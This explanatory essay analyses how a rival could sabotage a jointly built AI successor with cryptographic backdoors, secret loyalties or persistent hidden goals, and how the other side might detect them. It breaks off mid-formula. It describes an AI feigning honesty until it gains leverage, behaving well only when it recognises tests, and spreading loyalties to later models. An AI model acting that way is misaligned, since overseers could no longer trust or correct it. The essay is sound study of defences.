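# Rare-trigger backdoors and persistent hidden goals in an AI successor built jointly by rivals

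## Two rivals, one successor, and how either could sabotage it

Two AI systems with conflicting goals, or the groups of people behind them, may prefer building a third AI together to fighting over resources. They agree on *compromise goals* that serve both sides, build a *shared successor* to pursue them, and hand their resources over to it. This works only if the successor actually pursues the compromise goals. Either rival could sabotage it during construction by planting a secret trigger that changes its behaviour only on very rare inputs, or by giving it a hidden goal that always influences what it does.

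No one has yet built a shared successor. The theory comes mostly from online discussions of AI and decision theory. The experiments come from security research on ordinary machine-learning models, where the usual worry is an outsider or a disloyal employee at a single developer. Applying their results to a successor built by two rivals is an inference.

### Why two AIs might merge

The idea goes back to SL4, a mailing list for discussing superintelligent AI. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing deals because each side knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of those costs but brings agency costs, the ongoing losses when managers and employees pursue their own ends instead of the owners'.

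Dai suggested that AIs could merge without the agency costs. Two AIs would build a third that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which assign each possible outcome a number for how much an agent values it. They would then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. A company has to supervise its managers for as long as it exists, but the two AIs would have to check the new one only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

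In later discussion Dai called the technique *secure joint construction*. The two AIs trade proposals for the successor's decision procedure until they agree on one. They then build the successor together, and each monitors the work to make sure it follows the agreed design. Finally, each transfers its resources to the successor and shuts down. The method adapts a suggestion by Tim Freeman, another participant in these discussions, that an AI could prove to a stranger what code it runs by rebuilding itself from scratch while the stranger watches.

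Secure joint construction enforces a bargain as a court would, but the two sides must reach that bargain by some other means. One hazard is that A might transfer everything to the successor while B keeps its share. Dai's answer was to have the successor act exactly as A would have acted alone if B fails to transfer, and vice versa, so that neither side loses by going first. Dai conceded that all of this requires technology that does not exist.

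A decade later, Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, argued that the ability to merge could become a large part of an AI's competitiveness. AIs that can merge do not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and an AI that cannot merge falls behind. Dai's example was an AI that lets a human shut down or alter it and its successors, which seemingly could not merge with an AI that lacks this feature. If Dai is right about the competitive pressure, rivals may also feel pushed to merge before they have good ways to check the result.

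### The compromise in numbers

Write U_A for the utility function of rival A and U_B for that of rival B. The compromise goals are then a weighted sum,

U = w·U_A + (1−w)·U_B,

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1 and says how much A's goals count.

In an invented example, A and B contest resources worth 100, and each side's utility is the amount that ends up serving its goals. A war would destroy 20 and leave each side with an expected 40. A merger would destroy nothing and give each side 50, so both would gain 10 by merging. A successor that secretly served A alone would be worth up to 100 to A and nothing to B, which creates the temptation to cheat. Because each side can expect 40 from war if it refuses to merge, a strong enough suspicion of sabotage can undo the merger.

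Equal weights do not guarantee an even split. If A's goals receive x and B's receive 100 − x, the sum with w = 0.5 is 0.5x + 0.5(100 − x), which equals 50 whatever x is, so the successor has no reason to prefer one division to another. If w is 0.51, the sum becomes 49 + 0.02x, which is largest when A gets everything. The rivals therefore need another term in their agreement. They can fix the division outright, or toss a fair coin to decide whose goals get the full weight, which gives each an expected 50. The example assumes they have fixed an even division.

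Within two months of the original post, Dai (2008) described a sharper form of this problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. Dai imagined one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail through a ruinous war or by converting half the universe each. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed. The AI with the worse chance would foresee this and refuse to merge. It would accept a roughly even lottery between the two goals, but the successor would have no reason to hold one, because an agent that follows standard decision theory never values a lottery above the better of its two prizes.

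Differences in belief can also block a merger. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents each values at 3. One try at the lock costs a dollar, which would otherwise buy something worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure of the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Acting separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from a try and goes ahead. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination 45%, expect 1.35 from a try, and leave the safe alone. The two AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge. So the weighted sum is a useful model of what two rivals might agree on, though it does not cover some bargains that both would accept.

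### What watching the construction can show

Dai's plan assumes that someone who watches the construction can tell what the finished system will try to achieve. That is plausible for a program whose goals are written in its code, but present AI systems are not built that way. A machine learning *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model's outputs score well. Nobody writes the goals in, and no particular line of code or number contains them.

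*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023) raises this objection. It argues that if AIs have no explicit utility functions, merging those functions makes little more sense than merging those of two humans. It adds that reading each other's source code would help AIs about as much as inspecting each other's MRI scans would help two people, at least until researchers get far better at interpreting networks.

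Dai had replied to a similar objection before. An AI might locate the parts of its network that encode its values, and two AIs could then build a successor that optimises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. AIs whose values could be cleanly separated in this way might outcompete those whose values could not, because they could merge. If this approach failed, two AIs could negotiate and build a successor with compromise values, even if none of the three had a utility function in the strict sense.

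These replies support the possibility of a merger, but they give much less support to the check that was supposed to make it safe. Suppose the successor is a neural network, and A and B watch every training example and every step of the computation. They can confirm that the agreed code processed the agreed data, but they still do not know which goals the network has learned. If A has hidden something in data that looks harmless, B will have seen and approved that data.

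B therefore has to examine the finished model as well. *Black-box inspection* only lets B feed the model inputs and look at the outputs, while *white-box inspection* also lets B see all of its code and weights. B should be able to do white-box inspection because both rivals built the successor, which would put B in a better position than most customers of an AI company. How much the extra access helps depends on the kind of sabotage B is looking for.

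### Backdoors, triggers and keys

A model's *policy* is the rule that maps each situation to an action. Its *input distribution* is the set of inputs it receives in ordinary use, weighted by how often each occurs. A saboteur changes the policy and can choose whether the change affects the model's behavior throughout the input distribution or almost nowhere in it.

A *backdoor* is a deliberate change to a model that makes it behave differently when an input contains a secret *trigger* and normally otherwise. The trigger may be a phrase, a pattern of pixels or a topic of conversation. The *backdoor key* is the secret information needed to produce working triggers. If the trigger is a fixed password, the key is that password. In other designs, the key lets its owner turn almost any input into a new trigger. The rival who planted the backdoor and has its key is the *trigger-holder*.

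The *difference rate*, written ε, is the share of ordinary inputs on which the sabotaged model behaves differently from the honest model the rivals meant to build. If ε is one in a billion and B tests a million random ordinary inputs, B has about one chance in a thousand of seeing a difference. White-box inspection may do better, although cryptography can be used to build some backdoors that no efficient inspection can find. B can also use *runtime detection*, which means judging whether an input is a trigger as the model receives it. B can do this after the hand-over without having found the backdoor beforehand.

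### A map of the possible sabotage

A rival could plant more than backdoors. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, study models with a *secret loyalty*, an undisclosed and intentionally planted disposition to advance the interests of a particular actor, the *principal*. Their examples of principals include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company. In a shared successor, the principal would be one of the two builders.

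Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* briefly describes two axes along which secret loyalties vary. Activation breadth concerns when the model acts on its loyalty, and ranges from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to the model's own continuous assessment of its situation. Action breadth concerns what the model then does, from one action the attacker specified in advance to whatever the model judges will best serve the principal. Both axes are continuous, but combining their ends gives four cases that are easy to tell apart.

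| | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | One altered output on a trigger | Goal switch |
| **Broad activation** | Constant narrow bias | Persistent hidden goal |

*One altered output on a trigger* is the classic backdoor and the subject of most of the research. A coding model might insert a security flaw whenever a prompt mentions a certain year. In the example with A and B, a trigger might make the successor approve one payment to A and have no further effect.

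A *goal switch* is a backdoor whose trigger makes the model pursue a different general goal. On A's signal, the successor would drop the compromise and start maximising U_A, by means that A never had to specify. A reader commenting on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* sketched a simple version, a prompt telling the model that it is secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party and that an unexpected mention of bluebells is the code phrase to act. The commenter argued that a capable model already knows who the party is and what it wants, so the saboteur doesn't need to teach it this. The post's author replied that getting a model to adopt such a goal through its training data would probably still be harder than teaching it a reflex.

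A *constant narrow bias* needs no signal. The same post describes an attack called Phantom Transfer. Researchers instructed one model to love the United Kingdom, removed every overt reference to the country from the text it produced, and fine-tuned a second model on the result. The second model still picked up the sentiment, and named the UK when asked for its favourite country. A shared successor with such a bias might always value A's assets a little too highly, and otherwise treat the two sides alike.

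A *persistent hidden goal* is an undisclosed goal that guides the model's choices in all situations, without any outside signal. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* calls this a non-password secret loyalty, and gives the example of a model that aims to advance one person's interests and spread the same loyalty to other powerful AIs. In the running example, the successor might claim to weigh the two sides equally but give A's goals a weight of 0.8 wherever it had discretion.

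In the left column of the table, the saboteur decides during training what the model will do, while in the right column the model decides during use. The model therefore has to know whose interests it serves, spot chances to advance them and judge whether acting is worth the risk of exposure. The boundary is not perfectly sharp. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a model could write out a goal as text by simple reflex and then carry it out, which would produce very general behaviour. Experiments have so far covered only part of this range, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* places the most worrying loyalties along its broad edges.

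A shared successor changes the auditor's task in two ways, though this too is inference, since the research on secret loyalties does not cover shared successors. First, there are fewer suspects. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts roughly 25 high-priority principals for a frontier model, with another 500 to 2,000 if auditors include every insider with access to training, whereas B has one obvious suspect, A. Second, the evidence is harder to interpret. Auditors of an ordinary model can look for signs that it gives some outside actor's interests special status. A shared successor is supposed to give special status to both A's and B's interests, so B would have to show that the balance between them is wrong.

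How much either rival has to fear then depends on three questions. Can a trigger redirect a successor's general goals, or only alter particular outputs? Must sabotaging those goals leave something the other side could detect? And what does a trigger-holder gain over a rival who has agreed to the same merger, knows backdoors are possible, and can still choose to fight?

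## What a cryptographic backdoor guarantees

B may be unable to tell whether A planted a backdoor in the finished successor, even if B can read every weight, has a large computing budget and suspects A from the start. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for some simple kinds of model in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

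Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories. This one reads a loan application and answers "approve" or "deny". The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it kept out of the training data, but the company could still build in a backdoor. It could then sell applicants advice on which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, to get approved.

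In a shared successor, A would take the place of the company that trains the model, and B would take the place of the bank that receives it. This comparison is an inference, because the theorems concern a model trained by one party and received by another. B helps build the successor, so it sees and controls more than the bank does.

### What "undetectable" means

Let *Train* be the honest training algorithm that both sides expect. It learns from labelled examples drawn from a distribution D and returns a classifier h, which labels every input x as either +1 or −1.

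A backdoor consists of two more algorithms. *Backdoor* takes the place of Train and returns a sabotaged classifier g along with a backdoor key. *Activate* takes an input x and the key, and returns a slightly altered input x′ for which

g(x′) = −g(x).

Whoever has the key can flip the classifier's answer by making a small change to the input. The definition limits how far the changed input x′ may lie from the original x. In a version for models that output a number between −1 and +1, the key holder also chooses which end of the scale the output moves to.

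The backdoor is undetectable if nobody without the key can feasibly tell the classifiers that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces. Cryptographers call this *computational indistinguishability*. Imagine a test T that examines a classifier and outputs 1 for "sabotaged" or 0 for "honest". Its *advantage* is

|Pr[T(g) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]|,

which is the difference between how often it flags sabotaged classifiers and how often it flags honest ones. The two kinds of classifier are indistinguishable if every test that runs in polynomial time has only a negligible advantage.

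Both terms depend on a *security parameter* n, a number the saboteur can raise to make the backdoor harder to find. A test runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. An advantage is *negligible* if, as n grows, it shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of n.

For B, a negligible advantage means testing is hardly better than guessing. If B thinks sabotage and honesty are equally likely, a test with advantage δ gives the right answer with probability ½ + δ/2. With an advantage of one in a million, B would be right 50.00005% of the time.

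Passing a test that cannot detect sabotage does not show that a successor is free of it, so even an honest A could not win B's trust just by opening the finished model to inspection.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish several versions of undetectability by what a test can access. *Black-box undetectability* means that no efficient test can detect the backdoor by running the model and observing its outputs. *White-box undetectability* means that no efficient test can detect it even with access to the model's weights. The white-box guarantee is stronger, since anyone who has the weights can also run the model. A much weaker version covers only tests that measure averages, such as the overall error rate.

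*Non-replicability* is a separate property that limits what people can learn from triggers in use. Suppose an observer can choose many inputs and see the triggered version of each. The backdoor is non-replicable if this makes the observer at most negligibly better at making new triggers. Repeating a trigger the observer has already seen doesn't count.

The definition compares this observer with someone who has seen the model but no triggers. This comparison is needed because many classifiers have *adversarial examples*, slightly altered inputs that they misjudge even though nobody planted a backdoor. An observer might find some of these without seeing any triggers.

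### A backdoor that fits any model

The more general of the two main results relies on *digital signatures*, which computers use to confirm who sent a message or a piece of software. A signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a matching verification key. The signer can use the signing key to compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the verification key can check that signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the signing key.

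Without signatures, A could make the model respond to a fixed secret pattern that ordinary inputs almost never match. But the model would have to contain the pattern to recognise it, so B could read it out of the weights and make triggers too.

Digital signatures let the model recognise a trigger without containing the key needed to make one. The model contains only the verification key, while A keeps the signing key as the backdoor key. For each input, the model checks whether one part is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the backdoor determines the output; otherwise, the model answers exactly as it would have without the backdoor.

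Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if secure signature schemes exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The original and sabotaged models differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so B would have to forge a signature to find a difference.

Non-replicability follows similarly. Every trigger that B has seen is a signed message. Under the usual security standard for signatures, a forger can collect signatures on many messages of their choice, and this must not help them sign a new one.

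The change to the input can be small. In a hypothetical example with 500-bit signatures and a million-bit input, a trigger changes at most 501 bits, or about 0.05% of the input. The signature takes up 500 of these bits, and the extra bit specifies which output A wants.

The result needs only the weak assumption that *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nobody has proved that they exist. However, Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* points out that all cryptographic protocols rely on them, so the guarantee holds as long as any kind of cryptography is possible.

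B could find the signature check through white-box inspection, because the basic construction does not hide it. B might then know that a backdoor exists and where it is, but still could not feasibly trigger it or find any input on which the sabotaged model and the original differ.

That would usually be enough for B, who could remove the check or refuse to hand over any resources. This kind of backdoor is therefore a much greater threat to a bank that only tests its classifier than to a rival with full access to a shared successor.

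A could try to disguise the check. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a shallow network can carry out some signature checks and look fairly natural, but they could not prove that it would pass white-box inspection. A could also try *program obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can understand how. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues that used obfuscation to obtain white-box undetectable backdoors but did not demonstrate them on practical networks. Two rivals could protect themselves from this by agreeing never to accept an obfuscated successor.

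### Backdoors that pass white-box inspection

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simple training methods, a backdoor can stay hidden from someone who sees all the weights and training data. Both methods start with a layer of random weights that training never changes.

The better-known method uses *random Fourier features*. The model multiplies the input by many sets of random weights and passes each result through a cosine function. Training adjusts only how the model combines these results, or *features*, into a final answer. The random weights normally come from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

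The saboteur runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and changes only the random numbers, replacing true Gaussian numbers with ones that have a faint hidden regularity. Quanta Magazine compares the Gaussian distribution to a fuzzy ball and the altered one to a stack of pancakes, whose stripes are visible only from one direction. That direction is extremely hard to find when there are many dimensions. It serves as the backdoor key because a small step along it reverses all the features at once, which flips the answer.

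The theorem's guarantee requires at least one of two problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, to be infeasible even for quantum computers. The first is to estimate the length of the shortest step between two grid points. The second is to find a full set of short steps in independent directions. An approximate answer is enough to solve either problem.

The link between backdoors and lattices is a proof by contradiction:

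1. Suppose B had an efficient test for the backdoor.
2. Someone with a batch of random numbers, either truly Gaussian or with the hidden stripes, could use them as a model's first layer and complete the training honestly.
3. B's test on the finished model would then reveal which kind of numbers they were.
4. Earlier work by Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang shows that an efficient way to tell the two kinds apart would give an efficient quantum algorithm for both lattice problems.

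If either lattice problem really is infeasible, B's test cannot exist.

This result exposes a gap in Dai's plan for secure joint construction, in which each rival monitors the building of the successor. If A supplied the random numbers, the finished model could contain a backdoor even if B confirms that the agreed code ran on the agreed data and that every later step was correct. Any proof of honest training must therefore cover the random numbers too, for instance by having both rivals contribute to them.

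The method that conceals the backdoor also makes it easy to copy. A makes every trigger by adding the same key to an input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key. If B obtained such a pair, B could control the successor's answers as A can.

A would therefore have to choose between the 2022 paper's signature backdoor, which is non-replicable but visible to white-box inspection, and its backdoor in random Fourier features, which is hidden from such inspection but replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method could allow a backdoor that is both non-replicable and hidden.

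Their other white-box result concerns networks with one layer of *ReLU* units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. It outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The classifier returns "yes" when the average output of its units passes a threshold.

Here the saboteur gives the random weights slightly more spread in one hidden direction that involves only a few of the input's coordinates. Shifting an input in that direction makes the units respond more strongly, which pushes the average over the threshold. As described in the paper, the backdoor works only one way, so in the bank's case it could turn "deny" into "approve" but not the reverse.

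Detecting this extra spread is a case of a statistical problem called *sparse principal component analysis* (sparse PCA). The belief that it is hard rests on the *planted clique conjecture*, which concerns a network of N people where each pair are friends with probability one half. Someone may then have chosen k people at random and made them all friends with one another (a clique). According to the conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell whether this happened when k is much smaller than the square root of N.

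With a million people, the square root is 1,000, and friendships formed by chance would almost never produce a clique of even 40. A planted clique of 200 would therefore be conclusive evidence of tampering if anyone found it, but there are far too many groups of 200 to check them all. These backdoors are "undetectable" in the same sense. The weights contain evidence of the sabotage, which a tester with unlimited computing power could find.

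The ReLU guarantee is also weaker than the one for random Fourier features. Eggen and colleagues note that a test's advantage shrinks towards zero as the model grows, but not fast enough to be negligible in the cryptographic sense, so B might do a little better than guessing.

All three assumptions still stood in early December 2026. AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, but none of these theorems depends on it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithms that refuted it as only slightly subexponential, which is far from polynomial time. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) reports that no polynomial-time method is known for detecting cliques well below the square-root threshold. Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattices in November, but it applies to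 lattices with special algebraic structure and does not improve on existing attacks against unstructured ones, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers. The theorem on random Fourier features needs only the general problem to be hard. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found undisclosed weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but the signature theorem needs only one secure scheme to exist.

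### Why the triggers must be rare

A sabotaged classifier has to be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, or B could expose it by measuring its errors. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that triggered inputs must have *vanishing density* in D, the distribution of ordinary inputs, which means the difference rate ε must be close to zero.

The reason is a matter of counting. Suppose B draws m ordinary inputs at random and can recognise a wrong answer. The chance of finding at least one difference is

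1 − (1 − ε)^m,

which is roughly mε when that product is small. If ε were 1/n³, then n⁴ tests would almost certainly reveal the backdoor, and n⁴ tests take only polynomial time. The same argument works for any other fixed power of n, so ε has to be negligible.

Suppose an ordinary input has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of carrying a valid signature by accident. If B tested a billion inputs every second for a century, B would try about 3 × 10¹⁸ inputs and have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of hitting a trigger.

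The counting argument works only if B can recognise a wrong answer. A bank can compare the classifier's decisions with records of past loans. In a shared successor, B would need to judge whether a decision honoured the compromise goals, which could be much harder. The signature backdoor does not rely on this difficulty. Even if B ran the original model beside the sabotaged one and compared their answers, it would have no feasible way to find an input on which they differ.

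This guarantee matters to two rivals mainly because it requires a backdoor to leave ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. If the results apply to a shared successor, the successor would pursue the compromise goals on practically every input until someone used the key. The backdoor would give A no noticeable benefit before then. A would also need a way to give the successor a trigger after the hand-over, but in Dai's plan both rivals have shut down by then.

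A *persistent hidden goal* does not have this protection if it changes a noticeable share of ordinary decisions, because B could find those changes in a large enough sample, provided it could recognise them.

Triggers are rare only among inputs that arise without the key. Activate can turn almost any input into a trigger, so a trigger-holder who can send the successor messages could use the backdoor as often as those messages get through. A low ε therefore does not limit the damage the backdoor could do once A starts using it.

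Which inputs count as ordinary also matters. B's tests before the hand-over draw on situations that B can simulate, but the successor may later face very different ones, such as controlling both sides' resources. A trigger tied to such a situation could be common after the hand-over without appearing in any test. The signature backdoor's triggers, by contrast, remain infeasible to produce without the key in any situation.

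The theorems also prevent B from ruling out triggers by proving that no small change to an input can flip the successor's answer, at least for the kinds of model they cover. Suppose a version of Train produces only classifiers with no adversarial examples. If that version has an undetectable backdoor, there is another classifier that looks the same to every efficient test but has a nearby trigger for every input. No efficient test could then certify that a classifier from an untrusted source is robust. B could still try to reduce the effect of small changes by adding noise to the inputs, which does not require finding the backdoor.

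### Whether more training removes a backdoor

If B cannot find a backdoor, B might try to erase it by training the successor further. The standard training method, *gradient descent*, uses a *loss function* that scores how bad the model's outputs are. It calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

These calculated rates of change make up the gradient, written ∇ℓ(w) for a loss function ℓ and weights w. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network *persistent* for a given loss if

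∇ℓ(w) = 0.

When the gradient is zero, gradient descent leaves the weights where they are, however many steps B runs.

Most natural versions of the signature backdoor are already persistent. Without the key, B can only train on inputs that have no valid signature. The signature check returns "no" on all of these, and still does after a slight change to one of its weights. If the check ends in a suitable unit, such as a ReLU or one that switches sharply between two values, the check's weights have zero gradient. B's training can then improve the rest of the model while leaving the backdoor intact.

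Goldwasser and colleagues also proved, more generally, that any neural network can be converted into one that computes exactly the same function and that gradient descent cannot change under any loss. The new network is only a constant factor larger and has one extra layer. It is built with redundancy, so a small change to any single weight never affects the output.

In practice, B could detect this kind of protection by running a few steps of training and seeing that none of the successor's weights had changed, which would be very strange for a neural network. Partial persistence would be harder to notice, since the weights outside the signature check would still change during training.

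Persistence here also means only that the backdoor survives gradient descent. B can still delete parts of the network or train a new one from scratch. Many modern networks also use units that respond smoothly to small changes, so their gradients are seldom exactly zero, and further training might slowly wear down a backdoor.

Nobody has shown that the white-box undetectable backdoors are persistent, and Goldwasser and colleagues left this as an open question. Those backdoors sit in a layer of random weights that the honest training method never changes. Training a modern deep network usually changes every layer, and Quanta Magazine notes that this could erase a pattern hidden in the initial random weights.

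### How far the theorems reach

The white-box proofs apply to networks with a single hidden layer, trained by methods that leave the random weights unchanged. Aleksander Mądry, a machine learning researcher at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that networks with many layers are hard to reason about because effects cascade from one layer to the next. Research in 2026 extended the idea to modern image classifiers, but Eggen and colleagues conjecture, and do not prove, that their backdoor is undetectable.

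The guarantees also describe what happens as n grows, so they do not by themselves show that a backdoor in a model of a particular size is safe from discovery. With random Fourier features, the saboteur can make the trigger smaller, but this also shrinks the lattice problem that hides it. If an input has a million coordinates and the trigger changes only 100 of them, B has to search for a hidden pattern in about 100 dimensions, without knowing which 100. A very small trigger is therefore well hidden only if the input is very large.

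The proofs also give no guarantee to a saboteur who corrupts the training data but does not control the random numbers or the finished weights. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical methods can often detect the traces that corrupted examples leave in a model. If the rivals agreed on the code and generated the random numbers together, this less certain method might be the only one available to A.

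The theorems rule out any efficient detector, however intelligent its designer, but only if their assumptions are true. Human cryptographers trust those assumptions largely because decades of attempts to break them have failed. If B were much better at mathematics than they are, it might know of an unpublished attack, so A could not be sure that a backdoor was hidden from B.

These results all concern models that return a label or a single number. A shared successor would make a long series of decisions in pursuit of its goals. The signature method could plausibly override one of those decisions, such as whether to approve a payment to A. A *goal switch* would require the successor to adopt U_A and work out for itself how to pursue it. None of the theorems shows that a trigger can cause this.

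## Persistent hidden goals, and whether they must show up in tests

A could make the successor serve A without a trigger by giving it a *persistent hidden goal*. Such a goal guides the successor's choices in every situation, so it would keep working after A had shut down and could no longer send signals. But it may be easier to find, because B can watch the successor make ordinary decisions before handing anything over.

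### Goals, biases and switches

A saboteur who plants a fixed bias chooses the model's behaviour in advance. Joe Kwon explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that a saboteur who plants a hidden goal instead supplies only an aim and leaves the model to work out what serves it.

Suppose the successor always values A's property 5% too highly. A gains when the successor compensates it for a damaged factory, but loses when the successor charges each side a levy based on the value of its property. A successor with a hidden goal of helping A would overvalue A's property when paying compensation and undervalue it when setting the levy.

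*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes loyalties on both sides of this line. A model with *differential sentiment* thinks too highly of its principal or trusts the principal's word too readily, which is close to a fixed bias. A model that promotes its principal's interests has to work out what those interests are, and it pursues them even when they conflict with its other goals. A model with *differential corrigibility* falls in between. It does better work or ignores restrictions when it believes a task comes from the principal. Differential corrigibility would be useless to a rival that shuts down after the merger and sets no more tasks.

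A goal switch waits for A's trigger, so A chooses the moment.

A hidden goal can also wait without any trigger from A. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses a model that reasons about what its training rewards and performs well until it finds clues that training is over. ARC calls inputs with such clues *defection triggers*. In ARC's scenario, the model comes to behave this way through ordinary training, with no saboteur involved. If A planted such a goal in a shared successor, the result would look like a backdoor from outside, but the successor would decide when to act, and A could neither trigger the action nor cancel it.

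| | What activates it | Who chooses the action | Behaviour in ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed bias** | Nothing, it is always on | The saboteur, in advance | Leans the same way every time |
| **Persistent hidden goal, acting now** | Nothing, it is always on | The model | Leans wherever this helps A |
| **Persistent hidden goal, waiting** | The model's judgement that its chance has come | The model | Honest |
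| **Goal switch** | A's trigger | The model | Honest |

### The argument from sampling

There is a simple argument that B can find a persistent hidden goal by testing. It has four premises:

1. The hidden goal changes the successor's decision in a noticeable share ε of situations.
2. B can test the successor on a random sample of those situations.
3. B can recognise a changed decision.
4. The successor cannot tell a test from real use.

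As in the earlier counting argument about backdoors, n independent tests then all miss the goal with probability

(1 − ε)^n.

If B wants this to be at most 5%, B needs n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε) tests. When ε is small, that is about 3/ε, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − ε) is about −ε.

| Difference rate ε | Tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |
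| 2⁻¹²⁸ | about 10³⁹ |

The 95% confidence figure means that a successor with a difference rate of at least ε would pass all the tests at most 5% of the time. The probability that a passing successor is honest also depends on how much B suspected A beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

B could run 3 million tests on a fast enough system, but not 10³⁹. However, a difference rate ε low enough to require that many tests is useful only to a saboteur with a key, who can produce the rare inputs on purpose. A hidden goal without a key depends on situations that arise on their own. If the successor makes N decisions in its lifetime, the goal will change Nε of them on average. With a trillion decisions and ε at 2⁻¹²⁸, that is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ decisions, so A would gain practically nothing.

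For a keyless goal to change even one decision on average, ε must be at least 1/N, where N is the number of decisions the successor will ever make. B would then need at most about 3N tests. So, if the other premises hold, a hidden goal worth planting must be detectable in principle, though the number of tests could be far too large to run.

### How often a hidden goal changes a decision

In the running example, the honest successor gives each side's goals a weight of 0.5, while the sabotaged one gives A's goals 0.8 and B's 0.2. Suppose an option would benefit A by 10 and harm B by 30. The honest successor scores it at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 and rejects it. The sabotaged successor scores it at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2 and accepts it.

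The two successors agree whenever an option is good for both sides or bad for both. When the sides' interests conflict, the successors disagree only if A's stake is between 25% and 100% of B's. If A's secret weight were 0.51, they would disagree only when A's stake was between 96% and 100% of B's. A smaller bias toward A therefore changes fewer decisions and harms B less in each one.

Exact ties are an exception. When the successor moves resources from one side to the other, A's gain equals B's loss, and an honest successor has no preference. Suppose the rivals told it to settle such cases by flipping a fair coin. A successor that maximised a secret goal with a weight of 0.51 on A would ignore the coin and give every tie to A. A fair coin would give A ten ties in a row only once in 1,024 tries, so B would soon notice. To stay hidden, the successor would have to let B win nearly half the ties,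 so it would have to care about avoiding discovery as well as about A.

ARC argues that training would correct a deviation that appeared too often, because the model would keep making visible mistakes. ARC's threshold is a frequency of about 1 divided by the *VC dimension*, a measure of how many random examples it takes to learn functions of a given class. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights. If developers increase the number of training examples in proportion to the number of weights, a deviation above the threshold will come up repeatedly in training.

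This gives B little reassurance. In a successor with a trillion weights, a hidden goal could survive with a difference rate of around one in a trillion, and B would need about 3 trillion tests to find it. The goals that survive training are also the ones that sampling is least likely to catch. A could also plant the goal late, after most of the training that might have removed it. Training can correct a deviation only if the scoring method counts it as a mistake.

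A waiting goal can combine a tiny difference rate with a large gain. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expects that the best strategy for a secretly loyal AI is to "play nice for a long time" and act once it has enough leverage to secure its principal's position. (One way for it to act would be to pass its loyalty on to later models.)

Suppose a million small decisions divide 40 of the 100 units in the running example, and a single decision settles who gets the other 60. An honest successor would give A 20 + 30 = 50 units. A patient one could decide every small case fairly, then give A all of the other 60, for a total of 80. Its difference rate would be about one in a million. A successor that cheated on every decision by moving the split from 50% to 51% would gain A only 1 unit.

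The difference rate counts every changed decision equally, whatever its stakes, so random sampling puts most of B's effort into cases that hardly matter. B would do better to choose test situations by their stakes. If a successor always cheats on the 60-unit decision, one realistic test of that decision would expose it.

### Whether B can stage the decisive moment

Before the hand-over, the successor does not control both sides' resources, and B cannot give it control as a test. B has to simulate the situation, with all the details that would come with real power. B also has to guess which situations will be decisive.

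A faces a similar difficulty, because it would have to plant a goal that activates at the right moment without being able to show the successor an example of that moment. Forethought proposes studying this type of attack in test environments that hide some of the later conditions from both attackers and defenders, since neither side will know in advance exactly what a high-stakes situation will look like.

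If the successor can recognise a test, it can behave honestly until the test is over. Suppose it recognises a share r of B's tests and cheats as usual in the rest. B then needs about

3/((1 − r)ε)

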